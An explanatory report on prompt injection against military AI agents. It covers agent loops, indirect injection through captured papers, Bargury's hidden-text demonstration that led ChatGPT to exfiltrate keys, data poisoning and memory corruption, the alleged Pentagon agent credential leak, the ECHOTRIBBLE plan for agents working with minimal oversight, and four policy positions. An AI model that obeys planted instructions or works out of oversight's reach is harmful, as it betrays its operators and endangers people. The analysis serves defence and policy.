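# Prompt injection and adversary-controlled inputs against military AI agents

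## How AI agents read, and how text they read can redirect them

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. The attacker places instructions in the text the model receives, and the software acts on them as if they came from its user. Researchers have studied the problem mostly in civilian products such as search assistants, email clients and coding tools. Armed forces now run the same models, and much of what a military system reads comes from the enemy, such as captured papers, seized phones, posts on the open web and scenes in front of a camera. An opponent who guesses that a machine will process this material can put instructions in it.

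The harm prompt injection can cause depends on what the software can do. An agent can take harmful actions as well as give bad answers, because it is a language model run in a loop that reads inputs, chooses actions and carries them out through tools. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent by four properties: it takes in several kinds of input from its surroundings, keeps state from one turn to the next, forms and executes plans towards a goal, and changes its surroundings through tools or through messages to other agents. Prompt injection exploits the first and last of these properties, since the enemy writes text that the agent takes in and the agent then acts on it through its tools.

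### The agent loop

In a hypothetical case, infantry overrun a command post and bring back a box of papers. An intelligence officer scans them and gives the files to an agent that can summarise documents and request a drone flight over specific coordinates.

The officer types a request to summarise a set of scanned papers and get a look at anything urgent. Program code around the model assembles an opening text from the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool with the format for calling it, and the officer's request. The code then fetches the scanned pages, converts them to text and adds them at the end. The model processes all of this and produces either prose for the officer or a tool call, which is a short structured line that names a tool and fills in its settings (here, the drone tool and a grid reference). Ordinary code, not the model, detects the tool call and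 sends the request to the drone team. The code appends each reply to the text, first an acceptance and later perhaps a description of what the camera recorded, and the model runs again over everything so far. This repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of a tool call.

By the second pass, then, the text has at least four authors: the developer, the officer, the enemy staff who wrote the papers, and the drone system. The model receives their contributions as one sequence of tokens, which are short chunks of text that the software represents as numbers. If *s* stands for the standing instructions, *u* for the officer's request and *d* for the captured pages, the model calculates

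P(next token | *s*, *u*, *d*)

with *s*, *u* and *d* joined end to end, picks a token, and repeats the calculation for the one after. Any token in *d* can shift that probability, just as any token in *u* can. No rule in the calculation stipulates that *d* may inform the summary but may not set off a tool call.

Developers insert special tokens to mark where the user's words or a tool's result begins, and they train models to give the user's words more weight. This helps, but the markers are only more tokens in the same sequence, and the preference for the user is a tendency learned from training examples. A well-written database program fixes the command first and then accepts outside data into a slot where nothing can run, but language models have no such slot.

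Part of the problem is that agents take instructions in natural language. In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, Freestone contrasts natural language with programming languages, which people designed for instructing machines. In a programming language, each symbol has one meaning and the programmer makes everything explicit. Natural language developed among people who were partly rivals, and it is full of ambiguity that only context resolves. Armies limit this ambiguity in their own radio traffic by using call signs, brevity codes and fixed formats for orders, and by reading orders back. Freestone concludes that armies can use language models fairly safely for low-stakes work such as summarising and translating, but recommends against using them for tasks that call for high trust or autonomous decisions.

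Ambiguity is only part of the problem. Even when a planted order is clear, the model has no dependable way to establish that its author lacks the authority to give it. The unit can't strip every command out of captured military papers before the agent sees them, because the papers consist largely of commands, and the officer wants a summary that includes orders such as one for a battalion to move at dawn. The agent has to treat that order as a fact about the enemy and the officer's sentence, which may have the same grammar, as an instruction to carry out.

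### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, someone types a message that makes a company's chatbot abandon its assigned task or reveal its confidential instructions. This is a minor worry for an army because its users are mostly on its own side. The exceptions would be a disloyal insider or an enemy using a captured terminal.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an agent will later read, without interacting with the system directly. A user can then trigger the attack unknowingly, for example by asking for a summary. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of this method, and they credit Perez and colleagues with earlier work showing direct prompt injection on GPT-3. They attacked Bing's chat assistant, which ran on GPT-4,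 as well as code-completion tools and test applications of their own. Microsoft's Edge browser had a sidebar that let the Bing assistant read whatever page the user had open, and instructions on that page took effect even when the user could not see them.

Their central argument, drawn from computer security, is that once a model acts on instructions in plain language, running it over untrusted text is like running untrusted code. Two of their other observations bear on war. The attacker may not have to script the attack, since in their trials the model sometimes worked out the steps from a stated goal. The attack also takes less skill than earlier ways of tampering with language models, and almost no knowledge of the model or control over it, so a clerk with a printer could attempt it.

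The 2023 demonstrations were qualitative and used models that developers have long since replaced. They show that the attack exists and how it works, but they do not measure how often an attacker would succeed against a current system.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines indirect injection more exactly than earlier work, as instructions in untrusted content that influence an agent beyond the authority granted to that content. For example, a supplier may be allowed to describe its product but not to direct the buyer's assistant. The paper tests this case in three software environments, with GPT-5 as the assistant and six different models playing the buyer. The supplier could write only the text attached to its own product. It could not alter the listed facts, see the buyer's private information or add to the assistant's permissions. In all 18 combinations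 of environment and buyer, the injected directions raised the share of cases in which the buyer authorised the product. The average increase was 77.4 percentage points in the most susceptible environment and 33.7 in the least. No human buyers took part, so the size of the effect on an intelligence officer is unknown. The experiment is still instructive because the attack needed no false statement about the product and no action outside the assistant's ordinary permissions.

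### Other ways to the same result

Suppose the enemy wants the drone over an empty valley, well away from his guns. Prompt injection is only one of several ways he could get it there.

He can add a line to one of the papers that tells whatever software processes the page to request a flight over the valley. Such a line is called an injected instruction, and an agent that carries it out is called hijacked.

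He can forge a diary that mentions an artillery battery in the valley. The diary contains false content but no instructions. The agent summarises it accurately, judges a battery to be urgent, and requests the flight because the officer asked for a look at anything urgent. A human analyst could make the same mistake, and armies have long planted false papers to mislead enemy analysts.

The adversary can leave photographs among the papers, with the pixels or the printed pattern altered so that an image classifier labels a barn as a missile launcher. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example, and it exploits the boundaries between categories that the classifier learned in training.

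He can start earlier by planting text on public websites that a developer will later collect for training, so that a certain code word makes the finished model favour the valley. This is data poisoning, which corrupts the model before the officer switches it on. Or he can steal the drone team's password and enter the request himself, which is ordinary hacking and involves no language model.

The drone flies over the same valley in every case, but the remedies have little in common. Checking the diary against other intelligence may expose the forged battery, but it doesn't help against an injected instruction, which need not contain any claim an analyst could check. A better password stops the thief but not the attack through the scanned page, because the unit itself gave that page to the agent. Chu similarly complains that the research literature uses "adversarial inputs" for both numerical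 tampering with a model's internal representation of text and a planted document that corrupts an agent's memory. The tampering needs a defence in the model, while the document needs one in whatever manages the memory.

Prompt injection overlaps somewhat with other kinds of attack. Words painted on a roof are an injected instruction in the form of a picture if a model with vision reads and acts on them. Injection can also resemble poisoning. Chu describes a document that an agent retrieves in a routine search, which corrupts its long-term memory and changes its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later. This is still injection, with a delayed effect, because the model's training is untouched. The distinction that matters most in war is between injection and false content, and it depends on what the officer asks the agent to do. An agent told only to summarise will at worst repeat the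 forged diary, but if it is told to follow up whatever looks urgent, the forger gains nearly as much control over it as an injected instruction would provide.

### What armed forces have fielded

The United States publishes the most about its programmes. Its Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, opened a platform called GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government as the first model. According to the department's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), the platform's tools are certified for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The system can retrieve documents and grounds its answers in Google Search. The department presents search as a safeguard against invented answers, but search also exposes the model to text that anyone can publish.

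Uptake was fast. The platform passed a million users within two months, by the count in the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini in August 2026. In September, as Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reported, a senior official put the total at 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel, with about half a million using generative AI nearly every day. (A headline a day later, over a report by Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, is hard to square with that total.)

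The Department of War moved from chatbots to agents in March 2026 with Agent Designer, a tool for building agents without writing code. The department's *Launch of Agent Designer* describes the tool as available to all 3 million personnel, for building agents that perform tasks in several steps and take in various data sources, such as agents that draft after-action reports or turn images into memos. Kelly (2026), Google's vice-president for federal business, described it as a tool for unclassified work. By June the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2026), counted "hundreds of thousands" of deployed agents. That number is hard to interpret because an agent built without code may be little more than saved instructions with some files attached.

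Most of this is office work, though some of it is close to operations. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that one agent, built in a tent alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, and that another cut the time to prepare spot reports for the White House's World Cup task force from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The department also intends to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks, according to James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense whom Harper quotes.

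The Department of War announced Agent Network, a separate and earlier-stage project for battle management, on 25 June 2026. The CDAO directs it, with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and South America as partners. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". Palantir, whose software underlies the military's Maven Smart System, is one of the contractors. The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and promises testing throughout development and fielding.

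The CDAO's own project list describes a broader scope, covering battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The two descriptions are compatible if agents prepare every step and people decide each one. Even then, the agents' job is to read intelligence, some of it written by the enemy, and turn it into what Defense One (2026) called targeting options.

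Much less has been published about military use outside the United States. The clearest case is Ukraine, where Freestone reports that Palantir supplied its Artificial Intelligence Platform as a mobile app. Soldiers type questions in ordinary language and get current information selected by a language model. Users can also build agents on the platform, but Freestone's second-hand account of battlefield use covers only the questions and answers.

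### Weapons, networks and data

An agent's authority is the set of actions its tools and credentials let it take without further permission. Three kinds of authority matter in military use.

Authority over weapons is the kind people fear most, and it has the least evidence of use. The stated policy for Agent Network keeps it with commanders. OpenAI's contracts with the department also rule out using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But an agent can have a good deal of influence without controlling weapons. The drone in the example is unarmed, yet a request for a flight still takes it away from somewhere else, exposes it to fire over a place the enemy chose, and adds the valley to what a commander will look at next.

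Army Cyber Command already uses AI agents on its networks and has been building a workforce of them since April 2026, as MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports. Its commander said their missions are to "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network". He added that a human remains in the loop for all of this for now, while his staff decide week by week what the agents may do alone. The command is also planning ECHOTRIBBLE, a project for agents that would enter an adversary's network, copy themselves to nearby machines, disable targets and erase themselves. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes the project, based on documents obtained by The Intercept. According to the project page, the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight", and it is designed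 to report back as little as possible. Nobody outside the programme knows whether a working version exists. If one does, the adversary will control nearly everything it reads on a mission, including file names and log entries.

An agent can also gain authority over a network without being part of any programme. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) summarises a WIRED investigation, which reported that a contractor had connected a personal coding agent to a Pentagon production environment, with administrative access, for about two months. The agent appears to have sent passwords and a network map to an outside website with a known flaw that could let attackers inject instructions into coding agents. There is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw, and Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without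 merit.

A hijacked agent with authority over data can expose secrets, though this authority looks the mildest of the three because reading does no harm until information gets out. Here too, the department is handing over decisions as well as access. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports a trial in which AI will help manage how the department classifies and handles sensitive material. If a hijacked agent in that role marked a secret page as releasable, the people and systems that rely on the marking would release it. An agent with only read access can also produce secrets that no file contains. A Broadcom executive quoted by MeriTalk describes a hypothetical system with access to maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected. Asked which units will struggle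 over the next 60 days, the system could combine them into an assessment of the force's weak points. An adversary could use an injected instruction to make the agent answer the same question and put the answer somewhere the adversary can read it.

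## Four views on what these agents may be trusted with

People who work on AI and security disagree about how much authority an army can safely give an agent that reads enemy material. Four camps cover most of the debate, and each would handle the box of captured papers differently. The first would let the agent summarise the pages but take away its drone tool. The second would keep the tool in the system but build the software so that nothing in the pages can trigger it. The third would let the agent propose the flight and have the officer approve it. The fourth would field the agent as it is, watch what goes wrong and quickly send out a corrected version.

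Few of the people who hold these views were writing about prompt injection in war. Some were writing about commercial software, and others about autonomous weapons in general or the slow pace of military purchasing. Applying their arguments to an agent that reads captured documents often requires an inference they did not make.

### Withhold authority

The argument for withholding authority starts from how language models process text. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* by its technical director for platforms research, identified only as David C. He warns against likening the two attacks, as many security professionals do. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database runs them. The attack is nearly 30 years old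 and peaked around 2010. Developers have since made it rare, partly by using queries that keep outside data separate from the command. David C doubts that prompt injection will become rare in the same way, because a language model has no such separation to enforce.

David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged outsider tricks into acting for him. Developers can usually fix such a program, but David C argues that with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does. If a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". He does not mention weapons. The case for withholding authority applies his test to them, on the grounds that few systems can tolerate less remaining risk than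 one that can open fire.

In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the American security expert Bruce Schneier discusses a demonstration by a researcher named Bargury, who hid a 300-word instruction in a document about company meeting policies. The text was white and in the smallest type size, so a person would probably miss it. In Bargury's video, a user asks ChatGPT to summarise a meeting, but the hidden text directs it to search the user's Google Drive for the keys that programs use as passwords and send them out inside a web address. Schneier concluded that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". He applied this to any AI working in an adversarial environment, meaning one where it may encounter untrusted input or training data.

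Two months later, Schneier and Barath Raghavan applied a military idea to AI agents in Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem* (2025). OODA stands for observe, orient, decide and act, the cycle that US Air Force Colonel John Boyd used to describe how fighter pilots make decisions. In Boyd's account, a pilot gains an advantage by completing the cycle faster than his opponent. Schneier and Raghavan argue that this advantage disappears when the opponent supplies the observations. Speed may even help the attacker, because it leaves less time to verify anything. They argue that a developer can have only two of "fast, smart, secure". A fast and smart agent cannot verify its inputs, a smart and secure one has to check everything slowly, and a secure and fast one needs deliberately limited capabilities. The essay does not discuss military deployment.

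*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) comes from the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of AI. It criticises the debate about dangerous AI for focusing on hypothetical help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons when armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets. The researchers warn that bad data could make innocent civilians more likely to become targets and that adversaries could easily game the tools, according to Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* (2024). They are also concerned that an adversary could extract and exploit personal data in these systems. They recommend isolating military AI from commercial models, according to the summary in AI Now Institute's *Meta says it's making its Llama models available* (2024).

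Isolating a model is different from withholding authority from it. Isolation might deny the enemy a copy to practise on, but an isolated language model would still read captured papers in the same way as a commercial one. "Friendly Fire", a proof of concept that the AI Now Institute published in July 2026, bears on the question of authority. It shows that an AI coding agent asked to scan open-source code for security holes may run an attacker's code on the user's machine. The agent has to read hostile material because its job is to find it, and much the same is true of an agent that defends an army's networks.

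Freestone's advice against high-trust uses of language models is probably the closest that anyone writing for soldiers comes to this view, and it still leaves the agent many tasks. The position is appealing because it doesn't require trusting the model. An agent with no drone tool and no way to reach one can't request a flight, whatever instructions a captured page contains.

### Contain by design

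David C's article also states the case for containment well. He advises developers to accept that the model will sometimes obey the wrong person, and to focus on limiting what it can then do. They should assume the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call, and plan for the worst outcome. The limits should be deterministic, meaning that ordinary code applies a fixed rule without consulting a language model, so wording that might persuade the model has no effect on the rule.

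David C repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange on X between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, a programmer who was among the first to describe prompt injection. The rule is that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. David C's example is email. No company would let a random outsider use its privileged tools, so a model that reads outsiders' emails should not have them either.

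Under this rule, an agent that has read captured papers may request nothing, because the enemy's staff have no privileges on the unit's systems. The rule differs from withholding authority because the loss of privileges can be confined to one component and one task. A separate component that has seen only the officer's request could keep access to the drone tool. David C credits Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich with one of the first major publications on mitigating prompt injection through design, in 2025. Some of the same researchers then helped set out different architectures for different uses.

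He also recommends a few weaker measures. Marking outside text as data makes an injected instruction less likely to work. Logs of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls can reveal an attack early, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones leave traces. He is wary of filters that search for known hostile phrases, since an instruction can be reworded in endless ways. He also tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

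A more general dispute underlies this one, about whether engineers can build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Schneier and Raghavan wrote that nobody can. A reader commented on their essay that people are unreliable too, yet in many countries we can depend on hospitals, shops and governments. A system can be more reliable than its components if they are arranged well, and advocates of containment are counting on the same being true of language models.

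They also want the work done early. Few websites had protection against SQL injection when databases became a core part of the web, and break-ins and leaks continued for a decade before better defaults became common. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if developers build generative AI into most applications without planning for prompt injection.

Some of this thinking has reached American national security policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave senior defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until about 3 October, to write a joint strategy that sets baseline AI security practices. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that US forces depend on. An injected instruction that diverted an agent from its task would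 arguably count as degrading it, but the memorandum does not mention prompt injection. It also does not direct agencies to assume that the model will be fooled, which is the starting point for containment.

### Keep a person on the decision

The best-known American rule on human judgment in the use of force is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including remotely operated armed platforms. Above all, it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

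That wording allows more autonomy than it may seem to, because a commander can exercise judgment in deciding to launch a weapon, without approving every shot. The directive permits autonomous weapons that meet its requirements. FAS quotes the 2012 definition of these as weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves after someone has switched them on. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for policy on emerging capabilities, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other outlets that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

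The 2012 text lists enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure, alongside human error and malfunction. Hijacking an agent fits that description reasonably well, although the list predates the term "prompt injection" by ten years.

The case for human approval rests partly on responsibility. Trump's June memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, which leaves no place in it for an agent or for an enemy whose text the agent has read. The case also rests on the officer having information that isn't in the agent's text. She may have heard from a patrol that the valley is empty, or remember that the enemy left this box of papers in a suspiciously tidy room. Schneier and Raghavan, who do not argue for this position, give a civilian example of the difference, in which a person finds a web address suspicious but the AI treats it as valid syntax.

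Trump's memorandum gave the department 90 days, until about 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The department does not appear to have announced a new version by early October. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The paper also proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. The proposal matters for agents because the directive governs weapon systems, and software that only prepares targeting options for a commander may not count as one.

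Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) describes a different weakness. Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous in service. The crew's rules require a person to approve the attack, but the weapon could proceed without that approval.

The department applies the same principle to some of its own software. Under guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026, developers must treat AI-written code as unverified input, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect security or safety, and developers remain fully accountable for the result.

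AI companies have tried to secure a human role through their contracts, as OpenAI did by limiting the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Other companies reportedly accepted a standard of "any lawful use". In March 2026, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) asked such companies by letter which models they had given the department and at what classification levels.

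### Deploy quickly and fix in use

In a strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, its head, Pete Hegseth, argues for speed. He describes military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future, and says an army that waits for a flawless system will fall behind one that doesn't. In his view, moving too slowly is more dangerous than fielding models with "imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend.

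The memorandum describes how AI tools should be fixed while in use. Units get the tools early and report back within days, and developers release updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". New models are to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. Hegseth wants modular systems so that engineers can replace components at the speed of the commercial market. He also wants small teams to compete, which he expects to bring AI into the forces faster than central planning would. He describes a process in which "failure accelerates learning and improvement".

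The public text of the memorandum does not mention prompt injection, but its reasoning can be extended to it. Hegseth writes that frontier models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", which would make an old model the riskier choice. An enemy who spent months testing hidden text against one model might find that the army had replaced it. On this view, an army also learns more about real attacks by running agents in the field than by testing them for another year.

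To gain this speed, Hegseth would remove many existing checks. Under the memorandum, the department must eliminate "blockers" in areas that include test and evaluation and the formal approval a system needs before it may operate. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't set by statute. Officials who refuse a data request from the department's AI office have seven days to justify the refusal, and the office is to speed up access to data across security domains. Hegseth's view is that a late system also endangers soldiers. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

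Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, receives the monthly progress reports on this programme. He wants the companies to share the burden of safety. At an event on 4 June 2026, he said they "have a responsibility" to be careful and thoughtful about the "weaponization potential" of their models, according to Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026). He was referring to the potential use of models such as Anthropic's Mythos as cyber weapons, not to enemy documents that hijack the Pentagon's own agents. He told DefenseScoop that the department encourages GenAI.mil users to check what AI has written, and added, "so far, so good".

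Michael does not accept that this responsibility gives companies a say over military use. He has warned that no private company should be able to dictate the military's options, according to Lazarus (2026), in *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official*. Hegseth's memorandum had already ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days. When Anthropic held to its limits in February, Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts, according to Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. A US appeals court has since upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline listed alongside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

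Klare sees a more cautious administration since June. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary process for companies to submit their most advanced models for government review before release. In a memorandum three days later, Trump called for "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, which Klare regards as a departure from earlier guidance. But in the same memorandum he told agencies to speed up adoption and remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to build and provide autonomous and robotic systems across the forces. His reason, quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, was that the "pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it".

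### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement depends on five questions of fact. The first is whether an enemy can get text to an important agent. Withholding authority is worthwhile only if an enemy can do so fairly easily. Fast deployment looks best if the enemy rarely can, or if the planted text is usually out of date before an agent reads it. Containment can work even when access is easy, but the system must correctly identify which inputs came from outside, because a page with a forged origin would receive the wrong privileges. Human approval can also work, provided that the planted text doesn't mislead the officer as well as the agent.

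The fast approach works only if Hegseth's optimism about model resistance is broadly right, and each new model is harder to hijack than the last, even for an opponent who studies it closely. The case for withholding authority depends on a determined attacker keeping some real chance of success against every new model. Containment is meant to work even if the model resists hijacking poorly. Approval by an officer works only if models resist well enough that most of the requests reaching her are genuine, since she can't investigate each one.

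The choice among the four views also depends on the size of the harm. Deploying first makes sense if the force can notice its mistakes and recover from them, and if they do less harm than falling behind would. Withholding authority makes sense if some mistakes, such as a strike on friendly troops, are so grave that even one is too many. For the other two views, which rely on technical limits and human approval, how the harm happens matters as much as its size. Engineers can block only the kinds of action they anticipated, and an officer can refuse only what someone asks her to approve. Both safeguards would offer less protection if most of the damage came from slanted summaries that a commander reads and believes.

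Containment also has to restrain a hijacked agent while leaving it able to do useful work. If it can do both, the case for withholding authority is much weaker. Hegseth's approach depends on engineers being able to add safeguards to a system already in service. Human approval doesn't depend on containment, though an officer's job is easier if the software has already blocked the worst requests.

The value of human approval depends on whether the officer has time to look, information that didn't come from the agent, and the standing to refuse. The third position works only if all three conditions hold under fire. The case for withholding authority assumes they fail often enough that a confirmation button would not make the drone tool safe, while containment depends on them only for actions its rules can't settle. The fast approach also relies on people, because Michael's answer on GenAI.mil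 was that users should check what the AI has written. That would have to work across well over a million users, and encouraging them to check does not hold an action back until someone has done so.

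## Planted documents and the enemy's reasons to try

The British repeatedly planted false information on their enemies in the two world wars. The surviving accounts give some idea of what an enemy can gain by planting such material, what makes it work, and how hard it is to tell afterwards whether it worked.

### Four British operations

In 1917 two Turkish armies held a line in Palestine from Gaza, on the coast, to the desert wells at Beersheba. The British had attacked Gaza twice and failed. They planned to take Beersheba next and wanted the Turks to expect a third assault on Gaza, so a British officer rode towards the Turkish lines and dropped a bag of false papers. The trick became known as the Haversack Ruse.

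A man who dropped such a bag on 12 September 1917 described it in a letter to The Spectator (1956). It held minutes of a commander's conference, a map showing troops moving to the coast, and a memorandum calling the country around Beersheba unsuitable for mounted troops. It also held a letter from a wife in England complaining about air raids. A Turkish patrol found the bag and received a reward. The German intelligence officer at Beersheba thought the papers were too good to be true, but the Turkish commander believed them.

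Major Richard Meinertzhagen, a British intelligence officer, claimed for years that he had invented and carried out the ruse. According to *Beersheba and the Art of Deception* (Childs, 2023), research had disproved this by 2007. A staff officer named Belgrave suggested the idea, and Captain Arthur Neate probably dropped the bag. The 1956 letter complicates this account slightly, because its writer believed there had been two bags and that the other was Meinertzhagen's.

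The effect is just as uncertain. Kress von Kressenstein, the German general who examined the papers, later wrote that he had dismissed them as fake because they pointed to an attack later in the year, and he knew the British could not start a large campaign once the rains began. In a passage that michaeldr (2018) quotes on a First World War forum, however, a Turkish staff officer, Colonel Husni, recalled that everyone except Kress and his superior Falkenhayn wondered whether the papers were a trap, which suggests that the two Germans were the least suspicious. Kress also had a reputation to protect. The attack on 31 October did surprise the garrison, but the British were running many other deceptions. Childs lists a bombardment of Gaza that grew heavier each day, faked preparations for a landing further north, and empty camps with fires lit at night.

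In August 1942, shortly before the battle of Alam Halfa in Egypt, the British Eighth Army left an armoured car for the Germans to find. It contained a false map of the "going", meaning how well the ground would carry vehicles. The map showed very bad ground across the route the British wanted Rommel to avoid, and good ground leading up to the Alam Halfa ridge, where British defences were strongest. Rommel's tanks headed for the ridge, over very soft ground, and ran into prepared positions. The British commander's despatch in The London Gazette (1948) credits the map, on the word of General von Thoma, whom the British later captured. But Thoma took over the Africa Corps only after the battle, so he was presumably repeating what others had told him.

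The New Zealand official history, *Alam Halfa and Alamein*, gives enough reasons to explain the short turn without the map. Rommel's columns should have been in line by 5 a.m. on 31 August, but darkness, minefields and bombing had scattered them over miles of desert. At nine he ordered them straight at the ridge, which he had originally planned for them to cross after a wider swing to the east. The history attributes the failure of the offensive to a lack of petrol and fighter cover. Rommel might well have taken the shorter route because he was short of petrol, whatever he thought of the map.

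Operation Mincemeat, in 1943, is better documented. The Allies were about to invade Sicily and wanted the Germans to defend Greece and Sardinia. Off the coast of Spain, a British submarine released a corpse dressed as a Royal Marines officer and carrying a briefcase. One of the letters inside, from a senior general in London, implied that the real target was Greece. The dead man's pockets held love letters, theatre ticket stubs and a note from his bank about an overdraft. Spanish officials let German intelligence copy the letters in the briefcase before returning them to the British, who soon learned from decrypted German messages that the Germans had accepted them as genuine. The Germans sent an armoured division from France to Greece. Even here, how much the letters contributed is unclear, since Hitler already feared an attack in the Balkans and other Allied deceptions encouraged that fear.

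The last operation used false reports instead of a planted find. When V-1 flying bombs began to hit London in June 1944, the Germans asked their agents in Britain, whom British intelligence controlled, where and when the bombs were landing. Aerial photographs might have exposed an invented crater, so the physicist R. V. Jones proposed mixing true facts. The agents would report the real locations of bombs that had flown too far, with the times of bombs that had fallen short. German crews who matched a time to a launch would conclude that the bomb had overshot, and would shorten the range. Some of the bombs carried radio transmitters that gave their true positions, but by Jones's account the Germans trusted the agents over their own instruments. The British later used a similar deception against the V-2 rocket. John Masterman, who chaired the committee that ran the double agents, claimed that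 the average point of impact moved east by about two miles a week in early 1945. The ministers who debated the scheme knew that bombs diverted from central London would hit people elsewhere.

### What made a plant work

In each case the enemy received the false information through a channel he trusted, and usually thought he had obtained it by his own effort. The Turkish patrol found the bag, the Germans found the armoured car, and German intelligence in Spain believed it was secretly reading someone else's mail. Captured papers reach a military AI agent in much the same way, because the unit has seized them and chosen to scan them.

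The planted material also had to be plausible, which took knowledge of the enemy reader as well as careful preparation. The wife's complaint about air raids and the overdraft helped make an invented officer seem real. Kress, by his own account, recognized the haversack as a ruse because its timetable didn't fit the weather. Childs ranks knowledge of the enemy's perceptions and expectations high among the requirements for deception, along with control over what enemy reconnaissance can see. At Beersheba, British aircraft kept the Turks from seeing the real troop movements, which would have exposed the papers as false at once.

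Deceivers also need to know whether the enemy has believed them, so that they can drop a failed story or build on a successful one. By 1917 the British had a radio intercept station near the Great Pyramid, and ships and aircraft that collected signals. *The Role of Military Intelligence in the Battle for Beersheba* (Noone, 2018) describes how this gave them very accurate information on the arrival of Turkish reinforcements. But the Turks sent many orders by runner and telephone line, and decrypted messages seldom reached front-line commanders in time to affect a battle. After Alam Halfa, the British got Thoma's testimony only when they captured him that November, two months too late to act on it.

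Finally, someone has to be ready to exploit the mistake. The false map would have been worthless without tanks and guns on the ridge, and Mincemeat without an invasion fleet. The V-weapon reports are the exception, because the British needed no troops in place. The Germans spoiled their own aim by feeding a false figure into a calculation the British understood. Of the four operations, this one most resembles an attack on an AI agent.

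### A machine as the reader

Every planted document had to get past a reader like the officer at Beersheba, who found the papers too good to be true. An injected instruction can bypass such a reader. It doesn't have to look like something an enemy clerk would write, provided that the agent reads it before a person does and then obeys it. Some models will refuse, and getting them to obey takes different skills from forgery.

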